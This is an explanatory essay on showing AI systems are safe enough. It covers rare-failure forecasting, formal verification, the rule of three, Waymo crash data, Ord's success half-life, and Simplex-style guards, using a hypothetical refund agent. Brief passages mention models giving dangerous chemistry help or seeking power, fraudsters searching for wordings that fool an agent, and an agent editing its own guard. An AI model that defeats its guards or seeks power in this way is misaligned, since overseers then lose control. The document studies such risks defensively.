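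Two questions on different subjects can have similar ratings, so a model's results on one are some evidence of how it will do on the other. A refund request about a wedding dress and an insurance claim about a bicycle might both need a little arithmetic, careful reading and a judgement about an unusual case. Assessors that learn from the wording of questions miss this similarity.

The predictions were right about 88 per cent of the time for strong models of the day, such as GPT-4o. They were less accurate on tasks and benchmarks the assessor had not been trained on, but the method outperformed assessors that worked from the wording by the most in those cases.

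A figure such as 88 per cent is easy to misread. If an agent handles 80 per cent of requests correctly, an assessor that predicts success every time is right 80 per cent of the time and completely useless. Suppose instead that an assessor passes 6,000 of the day's 10,000 requests to such an agent and sends the rest to staff:

| | Agent would succeed | Agent would fail |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 requests passed to the agent | 5,940 | 60 |
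| 4,000 requests sent to staff | 2,060 | 1,940 |

This assessor is right in only 7,880 cases, or 78.8 per cent, because it sends staff many requests that the agent could have handled. Yet it cuts the agent's error rate from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. Its value to the shop depends on how many failures it misses and how much staff time it uses, neither of which can be worked out from its overall accuracy.

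The method works best for common failures, because the assessor needs examples to learn from. A mistake that occurs once in a million requests will hardly appear in its data. Zhou and colleagues also tested separate questions with definite answers, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps, and an early mistake can change the difficulty of all the later ones. The shop would need new test results for each version of its model, and dishonest customers could look for requests that the assessor rates as easy.

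### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Rare failures call for a different kind of prediction, because a developer may test a model on thousands of requests before release and then serve billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) shows how to use the smaller set of requests to estimate what is likely to happen in the larger one. The method measures how close the model came to the bad behaviour on each test request, even if it never behaved badly.

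The method has five steps.

1. Choose a behaviour, such as paying a refund for an order that does not exist, and draw a random sample of requests.
2. For each request, estimate the probability p that the model would show the behaviour on a single run. For one specific output, engineers can calculate p by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each successive token, without waiting for the output to appear. For broader behaviour, they run the request many times and count.
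3. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the tiny values.
4. Sort the scores and keep the highest. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, suggests that these top scores follow a simple pattern. The highest score among n requests should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of n.
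5. Fit the line, and extend it to the number of requests expected in real use.

If these scores fall on a straight line, each tenfold increase in requests raises the top probability to a fixed power. In the made-up figures below, that power is one half, so each row's probability is the square root of the probability in the row above.

| Riskiest request among | Chance of the bad refund on that request | Source |
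|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | Test |
| 10,000 (one day at the shop) | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 100,000 (ten days) | About 1 in 3 | Forecast |

If the shop just ran each of the 1,000 test requests once, it would have about a 98 per cent chance of seeing no failures. With the forecast, it would learn that in the first ten days it will probably receive at least one request on which the agent fails a third of the time.

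Jones and colleagues tried the method on several kinds of behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry and choices that would give a model more power. They forecast behaviour over up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. In the tests of dangerous information, 86 per cent of the forecasts for the riskiest request came within a factor of ten of the measured value. If the method gives a probability of 1 in 1,000, the true value will usually lie between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, but about one forecast in seven will miss by more than that. This is far too rough to certify that a system is safe, but good enough to warn a developer about a problem before release.

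The forecast holds only if the test requests resemble the real ones. A shop that samples requests in March learns little about the Christmas rush, and even less about customers who share tricks for fooling the agent, because those customers will search for the worst requests. The method also shares a limitation with guards, since somebody must name the bad behaviour before anyone can measure how close the model comes to it.

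### Mathematical proof

A proof can cover every case at once, including those that no test would ever reach. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to build safety arguments from three parts:

- A world model: a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification: a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
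- A verifier: a procedure that produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification as long as the world model is right.

For the refund desk, the world model would describe orders, payments and how the agent can change them. The specification might require that total refunds on an order never exceed its price. The verifier would then have to show that no sequence of the agent's actions can break this rule. Where certainty is impossible, Dalrymple and colleagues accept a proven upper limit on the probability of harm.

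Engineers have proved useful facts about small neural networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. It proved that, for one group of these networks, the network never advises that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Each network had 300 artificial neurons in its hidden layers. Large language models have billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody has a way to prove comparable facts about everything they might write. It is also not obvious how to define "gives no dangerous advice" mathematically, whereas an aircraft's position is just a few numbers.

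Dalrymple and colleagues would let the large model write a small control program for a particular job and a proof that the program is safe, so no proof about the large model itself would be needed. A simple checker could confirm the proof before anyone ran the program. The large model could remain erratic, which brings this version of the proposal close to the tolerance approach.

The main objection is that a proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, including its world model, and cannot show that those assumptions match reality. Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that strong guarantees about the physical world would require far better models and measurements than people have. Proving that a new molecule will harm nobody, for instance, would require an accurate model of the human body.

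Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters:

chance of harm ≤ chance of harm if the world model is right + chance that the world model is wrong

Suppose a proof limits the first term to one in a billion, but the engineers think there is a 1 per cent chance that their world model omits something important. They can then limit the whole system's chance of failure only to about 1 per cent, and a stronger proof would not lower that limit.

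Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model does not need to be complete or exact. It can be deliberately cautious and cover a range of possibilities instead of making a single prediction. A model of the shop could allow a parcel to take anywhere from one to 60 days, and a proof that holds for the whole range does not depend on guessing the delivery time. Human experts can inspect the model's written assumptions, which is impossible with what a neural network has learned. While the system runs, a monitor can compare events with the world model's predictions and switch to a safe fallback when they disagree.

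This reply is convincing where the relevant world is small and well understood. Elsewhere, if the world model is cautious enough to allow for nearly every possibility, the verifier can approve very little. The monitor helps only if it detects a mismatch before harm occurs and a safe fallback exists. It is also a way of tolerating failure, so even the most ambitious form of the predictability approach relies on a system that can survive a mistake in its own assumptions.

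Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has since put £59 million behind Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple set up to develop these ideas. AI systems have also become very good at writing proofs that a computer can check, which makes the verifier much easier to supply than it seemed in 2024. Progress on the other two parts is harder to measure, because a computer cannot check whether people have described the world correctly or asked for the right thing. The shop could seek a proof that refunds never exceed the price of an order, since orders and payments are records in its own database. It has no comparable way to prove that the agent will recognise a cracked plate in a photograph.

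## Can testing show that serious failures are rare enough?

Testing can show that failures are uncommon, but it can seldom show that the most dangerous ones are rare enough, because the lower the failure rate has to be, the more tests it takes to confirm it. This is true of every kind of system, but the problem is harder with AI because the models change, people put them to new uses, and some users try to make them fail.

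### The rule of three

Suppose the refund agent has an unknown probability p of making a serious mistake, such as paying thousands of dollars to a fraudster, on any request. If the n requests in a test are independent, the probability that the agent makes no serious mistakes is (1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the highest p that still fits a clean test reasonably well, statisticians commonly set this probability at 5 per cent and solve for p:

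n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This gives the rule of three, which says that after n trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 1 in 20.

If the shop runs 30,000 test requests and finds no serious mistake, the true rate could still be as high as 3/30,000, or one in 10,000. At 10,000 requests a day, that is one serious mistake a day. The agent may be far better than this, but the test cannot show it. To show that serious mistakes happen less than once a year, the shop would need almost 11 million test requests without a serious mistake.

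Each failure in the test raises the bound:

| Serious failures in n trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n |
| 1 | 4.7/n |
| 2 | 6.3/n |
| 3 | 7.8/n |

A team that finds one serious mistake would therefore need about 47,000 trials, not 30,000, to support a claim of one in 10,000. If the team retrains the agent to remove the mistake, then strictly speaking it has to start counting again, because it now has a different agent.

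### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation has a much stricter target. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. They point out that this is not excessive, because a system that only just met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

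By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure to support this claim. That is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 340 years for 1,000 copies running in parallel. Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long testers would wait for a single failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the expected wait is over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

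Butler and Finelli also asked whether fixing faults during the test would help. In reliability-growth modelling, engineers plot how the failure rate falls with each fix and extend the curve. Butler and Finelli did this for six experimental programs. In one of them, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. Even if that trend continued perfectly, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last fault alone.

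Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that engineers can test quickly but that rarely has to act in use. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure during testing drops to 16 months. The refund agent has some of this advantage because the shop can run thousands of copies overnight.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini look back at their earlier paper and agree that cheap computing has made much larger tests possible. That leaves doubts about the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each result is correct. The shop might be able to run 11 million test refunds, but somebody or something must also judge 11 million decisions. If the grader misses half of the serious mistakes, the upper bound doubles to 6/n. If it can't recognise a certain kind of mistake,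 more tests will not help. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, list the lack of stable right answers among the main reasons traditional safety arguments do not transfer easily to AI.

### What other evidence can add

Engineers seldom start out knowing nothing about a system, so Littlewood and Strigini also worked out how much earlier knowledge can add to a test. For an observer with no prior knowledge who has seen a system run for s hours without failing, they derive

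chance of no failure in the next t hours = s / (s + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 and only a 10 per cent chance of surviving another 9,000. A 1,000-hour test therefore adds very little support for even odds of a million hours without failure, and an observer who wants those odds must have believed the system was nearly that reliable before the test began.

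That belief could come from a simple design, small changes to a trusted product, a mathematical proof or the developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini find that each helps only modestly. If a developer has met its target on all of its last eight products and nothing else is known, the chance that it will do so on the ninth is 9/10. This leaves a 10 per cent doubt, which is far larger than one in a billion. Combining several kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim, but usually not one thousands of times stronger.

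Some systems are extremely reliable. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) cites a fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 so low that someone who flew every day would expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. But that estimate rests on a vast number of actual flights. The limits on how much reliability testing can show also vary between systems, and Littlewood and Strigini object to readers who credit them with a fixed limit such as one failure in 10,000.

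Most of the evidence that helps show that serious failures are rare in aircraft is weaker for a language model, because the model's design is not simple in the relevant sense and a new version is rarely a small, well-understood change to the old one.

### Driverless miles

The same arithmetic gives less extreme figures for road traffic. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by the death rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring the fleet's own death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles.

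The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's easiest case. It says that this is still too little to compare fatal crashes on their own. For more common kinds of crash, it reports these rates per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers in the same areas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
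| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Three is a small number, but the 95 per cent upper bound for three events is 7.8, still far below 58. When events are common and the difference is large, a comparison is possible long before anyone can estimate the rate of the rarest events.

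These figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people than human drivers would have over the same distance. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that others can check. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study of about 50 million miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

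However, the comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them had entered a closed construction zone and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. None of these incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would not have appeared in the crash figures. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective changes, but the cars kept entering construction zones. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that Waymo also recalled 4,000 robotaxis over 13 incidents in closed freeway construction zones.

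For deaths, Waymo offers other evidence of the kind Littlewood and Strigini discuss. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the human drivers with its software. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but the result depends on the simulator, and reconstructions of human drivers' crashes cannot include the kinds that only a driverless car would cause.

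### Why fixing known failures may not be enough

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that fixing each failure a company sees works well if a few causes account for most failures. This approach achieves almost nothing if the failures come from a "heavy tail", a huge number of causes that are each extremely rare.

Suppose the refund agent makes a serious mistake about once every ten days, and the shop watches it for 300 days and then fixes every kind of mistake it has seen:

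| | Few causes | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of serious mistake | 10 | 10,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once in 100 days | Once in 100,000 days |
| Mistakes seen in 300 days | About 30 | About 30 |
| Share of the total rate that the fixes remove | About 95% | About 0.3% |
| Serious mistakes after the fixes | About one in 200 days | Still about one in ten days |

Both cases have the same number of mistakes, but staff can tell the cases apart by checking how often each kind of mistake repeats. If 28 of the 30 mistakes were of kinds that occurred only once, the chance that the next mistake will be of a new kind is roughly 28/30.

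Conventional software can have a heavy tail too. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running time. In another system, by the 40th failure, testers had run the program for 22 times the average time between failures it had reached by then. By the 130th failure, the ratio had risen to 70. The large faults tend to appear first, so each later fix takes more testing and improves reliability less.

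The argument is weaker if one fix can remove many causes at once. Correcting a line of code usually removes one fault, whereas retraining may make a model better at thousands of rare situations that nobody has listed. Waymo could hardly have cut injuries as much as it has by dealing with situations one at a time. But retraining can also add faults, and the trouble in construction zones shows that even a known and fairly common problem can persist after an attempt to fix it.

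### Small failure rates over long tasks

A small chance of failure at each step can become a large one over a long task. If an agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of ruining the task at each step, its chance of completing 693 steps is about 50 per cent, because 0.999⁶⁹³ is about 0.5. By the rule of three, 3,000 test steps without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate that high.

The philosopher Toby Ord applied this reasoning to AI agents in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumed a constant hazard, meaning that the agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task if it has not failed already. Its chance of success then halves with every additional period of length T, as with radioactive decay:

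chance of success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t/T)

| Required chance of success | Longest task | If T is ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | T | 10 hours |
| 80% | About T/3 | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | About T/7 | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | About T/69 | 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | About T/693 | 52 seconds |

The figure of 69 is log 0.5 divided by log 0.99. On this model, an agent that completes a full day's work half the time is dependable only for jobs of a few minutes.

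Data from the research organisation METR allow a rough check of the constant-hazard model. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50 per cent chance of success on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent chance on tasks of 27 minutes. If the hazard were constant, the 80 per cent figure would have been about 93 minutes, so the constant-hazard model overestimated the success rate on short tasks. A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so an agent fails at some short ones and succeeds at some very long ones.

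METR's curve cannot establish the length of task a model can complete with 99 per cent reliability. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to successes and failures on tasks of many lengths. Extended to 99 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, the curve gives a task length of about seven seconds, while a formula that assumes a constant risk of failure throughout the task gives four minutes. The two formulas agree at 50 per cent but differ by a factor of more than 30 at 99 per cent, so a company that needs 99 per cent reliability has to measure it directly. Newer models can do longer tasks, but that alone does not show how quickly their success rate approaches 100 per cent on shorter ones.

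### What breaks the statistics for AI

The rule of three assumes that the system and the mix of inputs stay the same after the test. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that evidence about an AI system may no longer be valid whenever its model, instructions, data or tools change. Lee and colleagues note that a provider can update its model without notice, so a business that rents the model may be unable to control when it changes.

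If the provider replaces the refund agent's model every 90 days, each version handles 900,000 requests. Even if a version made no serious mistakes in that time, the upper bound on its rate of serious mistakes would still be one in 300,000 requests, or one a month, and the provider would by then be about to replace it.

Waymo pools results from many software releases, and replies that safety researchers have long done the same with technologies such as automatic braking. Pooling gives a good estimate of the fleet's record so far, but weaker evidence about the next release. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to the software and vehicles make firm conclusions difficult. The old evidence is still relevant because successive versions have a lot in common, but nobody has a reliable way to measure how much. Littlewood and Strigini had already noted this problem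 for conventional software.

Changes in use can matter as much as changes in the model. Suppose the agent makes serious mistakes on one gift-card request in 1,000 and never on anything else. If gift cards make up 1 per cent of requests, the agent makes one serious mistake every ten days. If a Christmas promotion raises their share to 20 per cent, the same agent makes two a day.

A failure rate measured with random tests doesn't hold when people are trying to make the agent fail. If one wording in ten million makes the agent pay a false claim, random tests will almost certainly miss it, and ordinary customers will almost never use it. But a fraudster who finds it can send it every time. The failure rate then depends on how hard people search for such wordings and how quickly the shop responds. Testers who try to make the agent fail can reveal weaknesses, but finding none only shows that there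 were none they could find in the time they had.

### What monitoring can still establish

Testing is still useful for ordinary failures. Littlewood and Strigini accept that reliability-growth models often give accurate predictions when the required reliability is modest and the test resembles real use. Pan and colleagues adapt these methods to AI. In their approach, engineers decide in advance what counts as a failure, record every failure and how much the system is used, treat each retraining or change of rules as a repair, and check whether the failure rate falls afterwards.

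Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements (exits from autonomous mode) by four companies' test cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019.

| Company | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Estimated change per month |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.083 | 2% fall, not clearly different from zero |
| Cruise | 0.120 | 7% fall |
| Pony AI | 0.225 | 14% fall |
| Zoox | 0.593 | 1% rise, not clearly different from zero |

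The evidence that Waymo's disengagement rate fell was weaker after the researchers accounted for monthly counts that varied more than independent events would. A simple count of disengagements would have ranked Waymo worst because it drove the most miles. Pan and colleagues warn that a disengagement is not a crash, and that disengagement counts exclude dangerous driving that nobody interrupted.

For AI agents, the records needed to calculate failure rates mostly do not exist yet. Public incident lists describe what went wrong but not how many tasks the agents completed. A single shop can keep its own records. If its agent normally makes about 100 wrong decisions a day and staff review them all, a jump to 140 would stand out on the first day, because chance alone usually moves the count by only about ten. But if serious mistakes went from one every three years to one a year, the shop might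 not notice for several years.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the system around the software so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. They cite guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability. The shop's 30,000 failure-free test cases would support the same bound of one in 10,000.

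## How can a simple guard make an AI component safe to use?

A simple guard can make an AI component safe to use if it detects dangerous actions in time and replaces them with actions that engineers know to be safe. The engineers then only have to prove that the guard works, which is far easier than proving anything about the AI. This works well when the danger can be judged from something easy to measure, such as an aircraft's height above the ground or the size of a refund, but much less well when the guard would need AI to recognise the danger.

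### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It combines two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008, *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*).

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with the task of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot verify. They run the fast program but let it only rearrange the items, not change, add or delete any. A short verified program then checks the order in one pass through the list. If the fast program gets the order wrong or takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The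 result is always correct, and users usually get it quickly. The result would still be provably correct if a person sorting by hand replaced the fast program.

Checking the commands of a machine in motion is harder, because often nobody can say whether a particular steering command is correct. Engineers who use Simplex check instead whether the machine could still be saved after carrying out the command. Their design has four parts:

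- A capable controller that nobody has verified. It normally runs the machine.
- A simple controller that engineers have verified. It can do less, but it keeps the machine safe.
- The recoverable set, which contains every state from which the simple controller can still keep the machine safe.
- A switching rule. Before a command takes effect, the software predicts the state it would lead to. If that state is in the recoverable set, the command goes through. If not, the simple controller takes over.

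Suppose an AI flies a drone that must not cross a fence, and the simple controller can only brake at 5 metres per second squared and then hover. At a speed of v metres per second, the drone needs v²/10 metres to stop. If the software checks the drone's distance to the fence every tenth of a second, the drone can travel another v/10 metres between checks. The simple controller therefore has to take over when that distance falls to v²/10 + v/10 metres.

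| Speed | Braking distance | Travel between checks | Take over at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 0.5 m | 3 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 1 m | 11 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 2 m | 42 m |

A drone 20 metres from the fence can stop in time at 10 metres per second but not at 20. A real design would add a margin for wind, sensor errors and any acceleration between checks.

This calculation doesn't depend on how the AI works, so engineers can install a new version without repeating the proof. But the proof has conditions. Sha requires that faults in the capable controller cannot corrupt the simple one or the switching software, and that the simple controller always runs on time and works correctly despite every fault the engineers have allowed for. An agent with permission to edit its guard's code would break the first condition.

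Sha's main practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses the older Boeing 747's control laws, which engineers had understood for decades. The normal software should keep the aircraft in states that the secondary controller can handle.

### Runtime assurance in aircraft

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) turns the same idea into requirements for unmanned aircraft. ASTM calls it run-time assurance because the evidence of safety comes partly from checks during the flight as well as from design work. A safety monitor tracks the unverified component or the whole aircraft. When a measurement passes a trigger threshold, a switch transfers control to a recovery function. The threshold lies inside a second boundary that the aircraft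 must never cross. For the drone at 10 metres per second, the threshold is 11 metres from the fence and the second boundary is the fence.

Designers must also identify the situations in which the monitor can detect trouble and those in which a recovery function can deal with it, and they may use the system only where both are possible. For example, a monitor that detects an engine fire does not protect an aircraft that has no way to put the fire out. ASTM also advises designers not to use a guard as a substitute for designing the guarded component well.

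ASTM gives the example of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which is in service on American F-16 fighters. The unverified component is the pilot, who may lose consciousness in a tight turn or become disoriented. The system leaves the pilot in control until the aircraft is about to hit the ground. An autopilot then pulls the aircraft up, and the system returns control to the pilot once the flight path is clear of terrain.

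Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and estimates that it can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. The manufacturer's count, in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, is 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped to develop the system, and each save rests on a judgement that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. The US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*, and Israel will soon fit it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

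Auto GCAS is good evidence that a guard can work without anybody understanding the component it guards, since nobody can verify a pilot. But its task is unusually easy, because it deals with only one danger, the ground does not move, and pulling up is nearly always the right response.

### Why guard a model instead of examining it?

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards because the conventional way of assuring a component does not work for AI. Engineers normally list the hazards, write requirements that address them, turn the requirements into a specification, and build the component. They then have to show that the specification meets the requirements, that the code meets the specification, and that anything extra in the component does no harm.

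A trained model has no such chain to check. Engineers cannot strongly guarantee that a model that does well on its training examples will also do well on similar cases, and nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. AI that follows written rules has a related problem, because rules that each seem sensible can contradict one another or leave gaps.

Losing this understanding also makes tests less informative. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if the design gives engineers 95 per cent confidence that a system has no faults, a test of n hours without a failure makes another 10n hours without one likely. Without that confidence, the same test gives only even odds of another n hours without a failure. They accept that researchers have linked some groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but in 2025 they judged this still far from the understanding needed for assurance.

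They would therefore arrange guards in a hierarchy. A guard close to the AI may use some AI itself, as long as it has a simpler guard of its own, and the last guard should be one that engineers can assure by conventional methods. Nuclear plants already have such a hierarchy without AI. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe range without stopping it, and a shutdown system stops it if the limitation system fails. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system, but the limitation system is still valuable because it reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive.

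At the refund desk, a second AI model could review each refund the agent proposes, and a fixed limit could block any large payment the reviewer let through. The shop would base its safety claim on the limit alone. The reviewer would reduce how often the limit had to block a payment, and might catch wrong refunds below the limit.

### How much safety a simple guard adds

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how reliable engineers can claim such an arrangement is. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults, so it had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and its designers might plausibly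 have claimed that it had no design faults.

Engineers cannot simply multiply the failure rates of two such channels, because a situation that defeats one is more likely than usual to defeat the other. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by using a different number for the simple channel. They take the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument has three steps:

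1. The system fails only if the complex channel fails and the simple channel is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect simple channel, namely that it fails whenever the complex one does.
3. The simple channel either has a fault or does not, and this does not change from one demand to the next. A failure of the complex channel on a hard demand therefore reveals nothing about it, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

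The result is an upper bound:

chance that both fail on a demand ≤ chance that the complex channel fails × chance that the simple channel is imperfect

If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the simple one is imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

Suppose the shop most wants to avoid refunding more than $500 on an order without staff approval. In tests, the agent attempts such a refund on one request in 1,000. A page of code blocks these refunds, and after careful review the team believes there is a 1 per cent chance that the code has any flaw. The chance of an excessive refund is then at most 1 in 100,000 per request, or an average of one every ten days.

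That average combines two possibilities. There is a 99 per cent chance that the limit is perfect, in which case the shop will never pay an excessive refund, and a 1 per cent chance that it is flawed, in which case the shop might pay up to ten a day. The chance of ever paying one is therefore at most 1 per cent, however many requests arrive. If each request instead carried a separate 1 in 100,000 risk, the shop would almost certainly pay an excessive refund within two months.

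The bound depends on several assumptions:

- Either channel can prevent the harm by itself. The agent must have no other way to pay.
- "Perfect" refers to the real danger and not to the written requirement. Code that faithfully limits each payment to $500 is imperfect if the agent can make two payments of $400 on the same order.
- The tests of the complex channel resemble real use. Littlewood and Rushby think that such tests can support claims down to about 1 in 10,000.
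- The channels share very little. If both read an order's price from a faulty database, the limit may fail along with the agent.
- Nobody has found a fault in the simple channel. If somebody does, Littlewood and Rushby say, the claim of perfection collapses and engineers must replace the whole channel.

The 1 per cent is also a judgement, since nobody can measure the chance of a flaw in one page of code by counting. Doubts about the two channels can be connected as well. If the team misunderstood how refunds work, both the agent and the limit are probably worse than it believes. Littlewood and Rushby add a term, C, for problems common to both channels:

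chance of system failure ≤ C + chance that the complex channel fails × chance that the simple channel is imperfect

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, which matches the cap that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common causes. The bound for the shop then doubles to 2 in 100,000. Making the limit ten times more trustworthy would lower the bound only to 1.1 in 100,000, because C would account for nearly all of it. A later section covers layers that fail together.

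Some engineers may be unwilling to claim that even simple code is perfect. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

### When the guard has to see

A refund limit only has to check a number, but a guard that stops a self-driving car from hitting people has to locate them, and engineers normally use AI for that. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the car's software into two parts. The perception part turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) into a "local model" of the road and everything on it. The action part uses this model to decide what the car should do.

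Engineers can guard the action part with conventional code that checks whether a planned manoeuvre leaves enough room. But if the perception part has missed a pedestrian, the guard will allow a manoeuvre that hits her.

In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software repeatedly changed its classification of her, between vehicle, "other", bicycle and unknown, so it never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same local model would have had the same problem. Bloomfield and Rushby say that engineers now have better ways to combine sensor data, but still no way to assure those methods.

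A guard can avoid some of this difficulty by detecting less. An emergency brake with radar only has to detect that something is ahead and measure how fast the gap is closing, without identifying the object. Defenders of such guards can also argue that a car about to crash has few options beyond braking and swerving, so the guard does not need information about how the situation arose. However, such a guard covers only some dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions.

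Engineers can also simplify the guard's task. A driverless shuttle bus with its own track does not need to recognise pedestrians and other traffic. Where a separate track is impossible, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several simple guards, each for a narrow set of conditions. In dense traffic, a guard might use radar and emergency braking. On a fast road, it could use cameras and conventional image processing to scan further ahead, and reduce the speed. Another component would have to detect which conditions apply. They think this could be simple enough to assure, but the approach is still only a proposal.

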